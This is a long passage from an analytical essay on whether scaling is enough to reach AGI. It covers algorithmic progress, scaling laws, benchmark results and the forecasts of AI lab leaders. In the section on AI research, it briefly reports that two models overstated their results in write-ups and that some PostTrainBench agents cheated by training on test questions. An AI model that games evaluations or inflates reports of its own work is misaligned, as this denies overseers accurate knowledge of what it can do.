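Compute and methods changed together, so researchers have to estimate what each contributed. They usually express a new method's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, the gain is 3×. This works well when the gain is the same at every scale, but it often varies with scale.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design has the same effect as 1.1 times the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations, and 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25. A developer who adopts the design and moves from the smaller run to the larger one gets a model as good as one trained without the design on 4 × 10^25 operations, which is 400,000 times the original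 compute. The finished model is the same whichever change comes first, so examining it can't settle how much of the improvement to credit to scale. If the developer adopts the design first, the design contributes 1.1× and scale contributes about 360,000×. If the developer scales up first, scale contributes 100,000× and the design contributes 4×.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in real networks. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and compared how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. They extrapolated a gap of about 77 times for the larger runs of 2017. At 2023 levels, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to even an early transformer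 would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352.

Most other changes didn't behave like this. As compute grew, a modern transformer improved at nearly the same rate as one without the main refinements made since 2017. The refinements also overlapped. At small scale, the separately measured gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to 21.7×, but the changes together gave only 7.9×.

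Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues. They estimate that the correction alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. At a fixed 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might be only about 20-fold.

The exact totals are uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls an earlier version of the extrapolation heroic. The abstract of the conference version gives 6,930× for the same period, about double, although the share due to scale-dependent changes is again close to 90 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues also used a constant 2× gain for mixture-of-experts designs, a figure they took from other research. Forethought points to two studies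 that found gains of 7× and 20×, and in both the gain grew with compute.

Even the speed of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They calculate that the methods seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, over which the gain is fixed at 2×.

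These results give some support to both the recipe version and the breakthrough version. Once the transformer existed, most of the gain came from making it bigger and balancing its size against its data, which fits the recipe version. But most of the overall gain depended on that one invention, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures, which fits the breakthrough version. They measured only the efficiency of pretraining, so the results don't cover human feedback, RL for reasoning or teams of agents, the cases on which the versions disagree most.

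Epoch AI thinks much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better data, such as carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Published estimates of the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency range from about 1.1× to 300×. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes gains from later training, is 10× a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×.

Because of this uncertainty, it's unclear whether developers have already achieved a millionfold increase in compute and efficiency combined. Compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the combined increase was about 390,000-fold. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it was about 160 million-fold.

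Scale also affects which ideas researchers find. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors, so inventing a good idea need not take much compute. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer because it kept working well with more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Forethought adds that at today's scale even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Bigger runs therefore make some discoveries easier to notice, and historians of the field can credit the same advance to scale or to ingenuity.

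### How long a new paradigm might take

People who think AGI needs a new paradigm often conclude that it must be far away. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, disputes that inference without claiming that language models will be enough. He asks how far back in AI's history the new paradigm would have to diverge from current methods. If AGI needs something as different as the transformer was, the last such change came in 2017. If it needs something as different as deep learning was, the last came around 2010, by his dating.

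To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will on average last about as long again as it has already lasted. If a years have passed since the last change, the rule gives

chance of another change within t years = t / (a + t).

The chance is one half when t equals a, and one quarter when t is a third of a. For a change as big as the transformer, the median wait is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three years. For a change as big as deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within about five. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI also think it will take roughly three to five years.

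He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers they needed now exist. As long as language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk another approach. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing alternatives, and then more scaling. This assumes that one of those alternatives works. Sutskever, who thinks scaling led everyone to do the same thing, told Patel that there are now more companies than ideas.

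The Lindy estimate is weak. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, Alexander himself reserves the rule for "true ignorance". His example is a passer-by who knows nothing about geysers and reads on a sign when one last erupted. He admits he doesn't know what the underlying probability distribution would even mean for AI. The formula that gives a 25 per cent chance of a new transformer within three years also gives a 25 per cent chance that it will take more than 27 years.

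The answer also depends heavily on which events count. Alexander's list of landmarks has the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, then nothing until modern deep learning in 2010. A forecaster using the rule in 1976 would have given a median date of 1985. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 makes the median wait only two years. The rule also concerns the next advance of a certain size, which might not be the one AGI needs, since the breakthrough version allows for several.

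Alexander calls the estimate a useful upper bound, because the number of researchers is growing and AI can increasingly help them. That is too confident for a rule that would have been off by 25 years in 1976. But his objection to the original inference doesn't depend on the numbers. Anyone who argues that AGI is distant because it needs a new paradigm still has to explain why that paradigm would be slow to arrive.

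## The argument that scaling is enough, premise by premise

The sufficiency claim is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. A model's prediction error will keep falling predictably as its training grows.
2. Falling error brings general ability.
3. What models still lack will come with more scale, or won't matter.
4. Developers can get enough data, chips, power and money.

Somebody who accepts only the continuation claim can grant the first and fourth premises and still reject the second or third.

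### Whether prediction error keeps falling

In 2020 Gwern used the GPT-3 scaling curve to forecast the performance of larger models. The formula in *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a loss of 1.73 nats for GPT-3 and 1.24 nats for a model with a thousand times the compute. These losses mean that GPT-3 assigned the correct next token a typical probability of 18 per cent, and the larger model would assign it 29 per cent.

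Gwern compares these figures with a loss of 3.3 for GPT-2 and concludes that GPT-3 halved the error. But his 3.3 is in bits, because he calculated it as the base-2 logarithm of 10, GPT-2's approximate perplexity (one divided by that typical probability). In nats it is 2.3, so GPT-3 cut the error by about a quarter. Even that is rough, because the two figures come from different test text. The mistake doesn't weaken his case. He asked what a further cut of about 30 per cent would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a cut of 50 per cent. If GPT-3's new abilities came with a cut of only 25 per cent, the next cut looks more promising than he thought.

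The formula itself is a bigger problem, because it has no floor below which the loss cannot fall. The later law from Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69 and gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00. A thousandfold increase in compute, divided equally between model size and training text, lowers that to 1.80. This is a cut of 10 per cent, compared with 28 per cent under Gwern's formula, but it removes nearly two thirds of the loss above the floor.

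Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows how costs rise as a model approaches the floor. If E is the floor and the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to C^-κ, then reaching a target loss L takes

compute proportional to (L − E)^(-1/κ).

The exponents Hoffmann and colleagues estimated give a κ of about 0.15, so halving the avoidable error takes roughly 90 times the compute. Lu's illustration uses a κ of 0.063, which raises that to about 60,000 times. Further reductions in error could therefore become too expensive even if the curve holds perfectly.

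So far the forecasts have been largely accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, as Patel (2023) notes in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in 2025 that GPT-4.5 performed as projected from all the earlier models, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. A year later, Amodei told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that pretraining was still producing gains. OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust.

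For RL the premise is much weaker. The published curves level off at a ceiling or form no single trend, and the method in its simple form wastes compute. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever explained to Patel that a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it produces a gradable answer, and that it learns nothing until then. Long attempts therefore use a lot of compute for little learning. Yet developers are putting more and more compute into RL, the phase of training whose returns they can predict least. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the later stages of training, often built on RL, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute.

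### Whether lower error means general ability

Gwern's case for expecting intelligence from text prediction starts with a model that guesses one character at a time. Before it learns anything, it needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5, learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. Between 1 and 2 bits, the text sounds human for a while but may contradict itself, for example by describing a person as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead.

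The mistakes that remain are rare, and avoiding them takes understanding. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that hasn't learned that Janelle is usually a woman's name will give "he" and "she" equal probability, which makes its score one bit worse. The whole sentence has 73 characters, so an understanding that every reader takes for granted improves the score by only 0.014 bits per character.

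Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that the gap between a model and that figure must consist of everything the model still gets wrong, such as what a freezer does to ice cream, or who is deceiving whom at a dinner party. "The last bits are deepest," he writes. He compares them to the decisions in a human life, where nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in jail.

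GPT-3 seems to have already reached the human figure, though. Its 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, and an English token averages about four characters, so it was at roughly 0.6 bits per character. The comparison is crude because the texts differ, but it agrees with *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*. That essay, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, points out that even GPT-1 beat people at guessing the next word. GPT-1 plainly couldn't reason like a person, so matching people at prediction isn't enough for general ability. For the same reasons, Gwern's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which assumed that GPT-3's error was twice a person's, is a poor guide to when general ability would arrive.

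Supporters can repair the argument by setting the target above human-level prediction. They can say a model that predicts nearly as well as possible would answer any written question, or would at least contain all the mechanisms needed for intelligence.

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* replies to the first repair with a thought experiment about a program that stores all its training text in a giant table and continues any passage with whatever followed it most often. Given enough text, the table would predict as well as anything can. It satisfies the premises, but nobody could build AGI that way because it would need far more text than could ever exist. A model has to reach the required level with data and compute that somebody can actually supply.

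Gwern had seen this difficulty, and the argument had always felt to him "too much like a magic trick". Theorists already had algorithms that solve intelligence on paper but would need computers bigger than the universe, and he saw no proof that text prediction was any more practical. GPT-3 persuaded him because it worked at an affordable price.

The history of chess counts against the second repair, about hidden machinery. Searching through moves was enough for a program to beat any human, though people once assumed it would have to form plans such as "control the centre". A model might likewise predict text with a vast collection of shallow rules. In the comments, one reader objected that the internet contains people reasoning, so the simplest program that predicts it would have to reason too. The essay's author answered that training needn't find the simplest program. A random forest, an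 older method that averages many decision trees, would also predict text better with more data, and few people expect AGI from a very large one.

Other critics start from the training data. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text, adding more text will stop helping once it no longer adds new tasks. The error could keep falling smoothly after ability stopped improving.

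In *Will scaling work?*, the believer offers two pieces of evidence against the view that models learn only shallow rules. Models trained on code get better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they pick up something the two have in common. And when researchers trained a transformer only on transcripts of the board game Othello, they could read the position of the pieces from the network's internals, although nobody had told it that there was a board. The sceptic replies that training compressed the data, and the model is only the result. In the sceptic's analogy, Einstein was clever because he could discover relativity, and knowing the theory afterwards made him no cleverer.

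That reply works against anyone who equates compression with intelligence, but the Othello result is still evidence that a model stores more than surface patterns. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* reports evidence both ways for GPT-3, which could play decent chess but couldn't navigate a small maze described in words. Somebody has to build the larger model to find out how much understanding comes at an affordable scale, because the thought experiments on either side can't settle it.

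### GPT-4.5

OpenAI did so in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, its largest model, which *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presents as an exercise in scaling pretraining. It comes close to testing the literal version, but OpenAI also changed the architecture and the optimisation method. *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) adds that the model had supervised fine-tuning and training on human feedback, similar to GPT-4o, along with new supervision techniques. But unlike OpenAI's reasoning models, it didn't work through problems at length before answering.

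OpenAI published its scores beside those of GPT-4o and of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model trained with RL. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
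| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every row, and by a lot in mathematics, which supports the continuation claim. But a smaller model with RL scored more than twice as high on contest mathematics, and GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it described as significantly smaller, also did better in many areas, perhaps because its training data were newer.

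The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of RL, because OpenAI didn't publish how much compute each model took and o3-mini could use extra computation on every question. o3-mini also did far worse on facts and on freelance coding. Chen's explanation, which fits the recipe version of the argument, was that a model needs knowledge before it can build reasoning on top, so the two kinds of training complement each other. A supporter of the literal version can still say that one more order of magnitude of compute was never going to be enough, but GPT-4.5's results gave companies a strong reason to use the next one differently.

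### Learning quickly and learning on the job

Nobody seriously disputes that people learn from much less data than models do. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the gap for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay supposes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which comes to 23 years of play. Even on that unrealistic assumption, AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much practice.

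AlphaStar isn't a language model, so the ratio may not carry over. But the essay's main objection doesn't depend on the exact number. StarCraft players keep inventing new tactics, and a program that learns thousands of times more slowly can't keep up. Likewise, in most jobs, a model with every skill in its training data would still fall behind when the work changed.

Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever says models are like the first but more extreme. This would explain why a model can do very well on a hard programming test, yet introduce a second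 bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

The obvious reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Patel's believer argued in 2023 that the genome holds a compressed record of hundreds of millions of years of experience. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already superb. But our ancestors didn't do algebra or write software, and people learn those quickly and reliably too. He concludes that people may have a better learning method that AI researchers haven't yet found. He allows for one other explanation, that human neurons may do more computing than we think.

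Amodei grants that there is a "genuine puzzle" but guesses that it won't matter. A language model starts as random numbers, whereas a baby is born with much of its brain already wired, so he puts pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. A trained model can also learn from its context, the text it is given to work with, and he places this between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, and he told Patel that models adapt well within a context of that length.

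The comparison with evolution explains why pretraining takes trillions of words. It doesn't answer Sutskever's point about algebra, since evolution gave humans no knowledge of algebra. Amodei's argument about context is better. If a trained model can pick up a new task from a few pages of examples, it hardly matters how inefficiently it acquired that ability.

Patel objected from experience. He has tried using models for jobs such as choosing the best clips from an interview transcript. He rates their work at about seven out of ten, and he can't help them improve over six months as he could a human editor. Amodei answered that programmers don't complain much about this, because a coding agent reads the whole codebase and learns at once what a new employee would need months to absorb. Patel replied that programming is unusual, because the codebase serves as a written memory and most jobs have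 nothing like it.

Amodei expects longer contexts to cover much of the difference, and he regards lengthening them as an engineering problem. Patel observed that context lengths had stayed roughly the same for two years, and that users report worse performance when the context gets very long. The alternative is continual learning, in which the model's parameters change as it works, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what the model knew before. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* lists this as an unsolved obstacle. One commenter asked why it should count against AI when people forget things all the time. People do forget, but learning a new job doesn't make them lose unrelated skills such as arithmetic.

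Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. He also thinks existing methods may be enough without it, or may at least provide much of what is needed. A system that relies on notes and long contexts might then meet an economic definition of AGI, though not a cognitive one that tests long-term memory.

Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining, fine-tuning and longer reasoning when a model is used are insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing capabilities they list include continual learning, near-unlimited context and reliable decision-making. They call these evolutions of the current approach, since large teams are already working on them, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture. Their position contradicts the literal version of the claim that scaling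 is enough, but is compatible with the incremental version.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which an AI has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do, provides some evidence on learning within a context. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public puzzles with the official testing software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually deleted its earlier moves too. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3 per cent, as MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes. A good part of the model's apparent inability to learn therefore came from the software deleting its earlier reasoning and moves.

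GPT-6 Astra did better still in September 2026, scoring 62.7 per cent with the standard software and nearly full marks with software adapted to the model (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In the adapted runs, it used fewer actions than a human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra can keep notes from one context to the next and search its older contexts, so a long job no longer depends on a single summary.

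These results support Amodei's view over Sutskever's on short tasks. They don't cover the kind of learning in Patel's video editor example, because a puzzle is over quickly, whereas an employee's judgement improves over months, on feedback that is often vague. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July that has models play a complex board game repeatedly, and found that they struggled to learn from their own attempts. That was two months before Astra's release, and models were improving quickly in 2026, so the finding may not apply to Astra.

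### Solving new problems

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked in November 2025 why trillions of generated tokens had not included one correct and novel idea in any academic field. Its author doubted that even a millionfold increase in training would produce one. By autumn 2026 this objection was out of date, because AI systems had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, and had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Genewein and colleagues list both results, along with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of runs.

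The speed of the change shows up in FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems whose answers mathematicians already know. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025, when the set appeared. GPT-5 Pro then solved six out of 48, or 13 per cent, with web search and code to help it, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. In September 2026 QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported Astra's score as 97.6 per cent, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

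Epoch AI had revised the problems in June, so the last score isn't strictly comparable with the others. The new version has 43 problems, two of them public, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The main scores use only the 41 private problems, so 97.6 per cent means 40 were solved.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* shows that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 problems and 55 per cent of the other 20. With so few problems the difference may be chance, but if OpenAI had cheated, we would expect the model to do better on the 28.

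These results don't test the literal version, because they didn't come from scaling alone. OpenAI credits Astra to pretraining, RL and alignment research together, and the systems behind the big proofs worked as agents, in some cases thousands at a time. The results do support the recipe version, which always allowed RL. They also support the incremental version, at least if you start counting in 2025, when RL for reasoning was already in use.

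Mathematics also suits RL especially well, because a computer can check the answer. Progress has been slower where checking is harder. The Remote Labor Index measures how many whole freelance projects AI systems can complete successfully, in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best score was 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. That is a fast rise, about sixfold in nine months, but the best system still failed about five projects in six at a time when AI was close to clearing the hardest mathematics tests. Under an economic definition of AGI, the freelance score is more relevant than the mathematics results.

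AI research is a particularly important case because if scaled-up models could invent whatever they lack, scaling would indirectly be enough. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but had already learned of the method, so their scores are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

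Agents reached a higher share of human performance on PostTrainBench, a more routine task in which they improve a model fresh from pretraining. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that the best agent scored 23.2 per cent, compared with an average of 7.5 for the untouched models and 51.1 for human teams. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions. MINT Research mentions CRUX, a Princeton project in which agents did research and wrote papers on it, but the researchers who graded the papers rejected them.

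So by late 2026 AI could settle famous conjectures but was poor at coming up with a better way to train AI. One possible reason is that a proof can be checked, while researchers have to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before they know whether it works. Amodei admitted a similar doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check. The Epoch AI test covered only one problem and two models, so it would be rash to infer a limit on AI's abilities from it. But it doesn't support the idea that the models of mid-2026 could supply a missing breakthrough by themselves.

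### Data, chips, power and money

In 2023, Patel's sceptic used a rough estimate to illustrate the data problem. If an AI able to write a good scientific paper needs 10^35 operations of training, a figure the sceptic admits is loose, then at 20 tokens per parameter the model would need about 580 quadrillion tokens of text. Llama 3 used 15 trillion, roughly 1/38,000 as much. Small efficiency gains won't close that gap, and the sceptic thought the whole case for scaling depended on models producing their own training data, which nobody had publicly shown to work at scale.

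The believer answered that RL becomes practical once a model gets a hard task right even one time in a hundred. Training can reward that one success, the rate climbs to ten in a hundred and then ninety, and developers move on to harder tasks. This is more or less what happened. Patel himself gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together would reach AGI by 2040. He thought the models would be stuck if self-generated data failed. His forecast was for the incremental version, since it counted on better algorithms.

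Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own raw output can make it worse. But a model that spends extra computation searching for a better answer can learn from that answer, much as the program AlphaZero taught itself to play Go. Simulations can also supply experience in any quantity. The researchers conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

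This answer works best for tasks that have a simulator or a checkable result. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* points to skills that leave almost no record. Psychotherapists rarely publish their sessions, business negotiators keep theirs private, and some factory tools appear in no video. Nor does anyone have a faithful simulator of a grieving patient. If models can't transfer what they learn from mathematics and code, data will remain scarce for much of ordinary work, however much there is in total.

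Reaching 10^35 operations would require 200 million times the compute of the largest run in Epoch AI's summary. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, that would take about twelve years. Genewein and colleagues instead estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together these multiply to about 11, which they round down to 10.

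Spending can't keep growing at that rate, because a budget of $1 billion would become $98 billion after five years and $9.5 trillion after ten. If spending stayed flat, better chips and methods would still give a 4.5-fold gain each year, and a thousandfold gain would take under five years. But better methods don't count in the literal version of the argument, and with better chips alone the same gain would take 17 years.

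Lu makes a similar point about prediction error. Under Lu's formula, with a constant supply of physical resources and κ at 0.063, the avoidable error falls by about 14 per cent in a decade if efficiency never improves, and by about 25 per cent if efficiency doubles every two years. Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency. If so, the argument for scale depends on a steady supply of engineering ideas.

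RL may be harder to scale. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up RL by as much again as developers already had would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The essay adds that users might hardly notice the improvement. The large gains of the following year suggest that this prediction was too pessimistic, though they don't refute Ord's arithmetic. Developers can broaden the tasks and improve the training method without multiplying compute by the same factor. But Ord's calculation remains a challenge for anyone who expects RL to reach AGI through compute alone.

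Money may run short even if investors believe in scaling. Amodei told Patel he was 90 per cent confident of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take one or two. Yet Anthropic was buying less compute than that hunch might justify, because Amodei is much surer that the technology will work than of how soon customers will pay for it. A company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and on that trend it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if he committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

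## Which leading researchers hold which version

Amodei holds the recipe version, and he has put clearer numbers on his forecast than most heads of AI laboratories. In February 2026 he told Patel that it was "a 50/50 thing" when he first saw language models scale, in 2019. He now sees a 90 per cent chance that his "country of geniuses" will arrive within ten years, and thinks it crazy to say that this won't happen by 2035.

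Amodei divides the remaining 10 per cent in two. Half is for upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half is for work whose results are hard to check. He reserves none of it specifically for the possibility that AI still needs a new discovery. Even so, the 90 per cent isn't his probability for the sufficiency claim, because the forecast would also come true if success came from a new architecture invented in 2028. The 50 per cent is also his recollection, seven years later, of a belief that had no deadline. He has clearly grown more confident, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

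### Scale with routine improvements

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and later co-founded Anthropic, said in a 2025 talk at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that when a model does worse than the scaling laws predict, he suspects a mistake in the training before he suspects a limit to scaling. He also said that models still needed other things to reach human level, including memory and better ways to judge work with no clear right answer, which fits the incremental version. But someone who suspects the training first will be slow to recognise a real limit if there is one.

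Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known statement of the incremental version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted about half an order of magnitude a year from growth in compute and about the same from better algorithms, which together make a tenfold gain each year. He also counted "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving a chatbot a computer and time to work. He found it strikingly plausible that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher.

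RL for reasoning arrived a few months after the essay, and Aschenbrenner can fairly say he allowed for it, since he expected modest training changes to let models think for longer. But "unhobbling" is broad enough to cover almost anything. If continual learning turned out to need a discovery as big as the transformer, a supporter could call that unhobbling too, and so switch from the incremental version to the breakthrough version without admitting it.

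Leaders of Chinese laboratories also aim for AGI, but the best-known statement from one of them is about efficiency. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and so had to study new model structures that do more with limited resources. He guessed that AGI might take two, five or ten years. DeepSeek couldn't buy all the advanced chips it wanted, which is reason enough to look for a more efficient architecture, and Liang didn't say that AGI would be impossible without one. The incremental version fits him best, though a 2024 interview is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

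### Hassabis

Demis Hassabis thought scaling might be enough for AGI but probably wouldn't be, though the press has presented him as both a champion of scaling and a doubter on the basis of a single appearance. At an Axios conference in December 2025, he said that developers must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because it would at least be "a key component of the final AGI system" and "could be the entirety of the AGI system". The Hans India's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* built its story on those remarks. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reported his guess that AGI would need one or two breakthroughs "in addition to scaling", on the level of the transformer or of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

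Demis Hassabis gave Kantrowitz (2026) much the same answer in January, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He said that either scaling up existing ideas would be enough or AGI would need one or two big innovations, and that if pushed he would be "in the latter camp". He thought the gaps were continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context and long-term planning. He was sure that large foundation models, which are broadly trained models such as Google's Gemini, would be part of any AGI. He saw the only debate as whether they were "a key component or the only component".

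By April his view had changed. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with "some incremental innovation", or that one or two big ideas might still be needed, and he put the odds at "about 50-50". The transcript is automatic and the sentence is loosely built, but the natural reading is that he considered the two possibilities equally likely. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) went further and reported his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. That wording is Axios's own, and it doesn't rule out the need for another big idea.

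His estimates of when AGI will arrive have also changed. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a sceptical essay from late 2025, quotes an interview from that January in which he listed several missing abilities and then said AGI was probably three to five years away. The essay's author found that combination hard to believe. In October 2026, Hassabis shortened his estimate to two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

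| Date | Is scaling enough? | Time to AGI | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Reasoning, planning and long-term memory are missing | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Possibly, but one or two breakthroughs are likely to be needed | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Much the same | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | About 50-50 | Around 2030 | 2030 |
| May 2026 | More confidence in the technical path (Axios's paraphrase) | About 4 years, perhaps less | 2029–2030 |
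| October 2026 | – | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis said at the start of 2025 that AGI was three to five years away, went back to five to ten years by that December, and by October 2026 had returned to roughly the calendar years he started with. Cheng Qian (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, instead describes a steady shortening, from five to ten years to three to five and then to two or three. Since Hassabis's dates changed this much within two years, he probably doesn't hold the 50-50 estimate very firmly either.

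His position on scaling depends partly on his unusually high standard for AGI. He wants a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new style of painting, and he would add physical skill. In 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", which Cheng describes. An AI that has learned only what people knew before 1901 would have to work out, without hints, the theories Einstein published in 1905. He told Kantrowitz that solving open mathematics problems, however many, wouldn't qualify. Someone who defines AGI economically could agree with him about every ability AI lacks and still think scaling will be enough.

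He also uses "scaling" broadly, and told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". So even the half of his bet that favours scaling is a bet on the incremental version, and nothing he has said supports the literal one.

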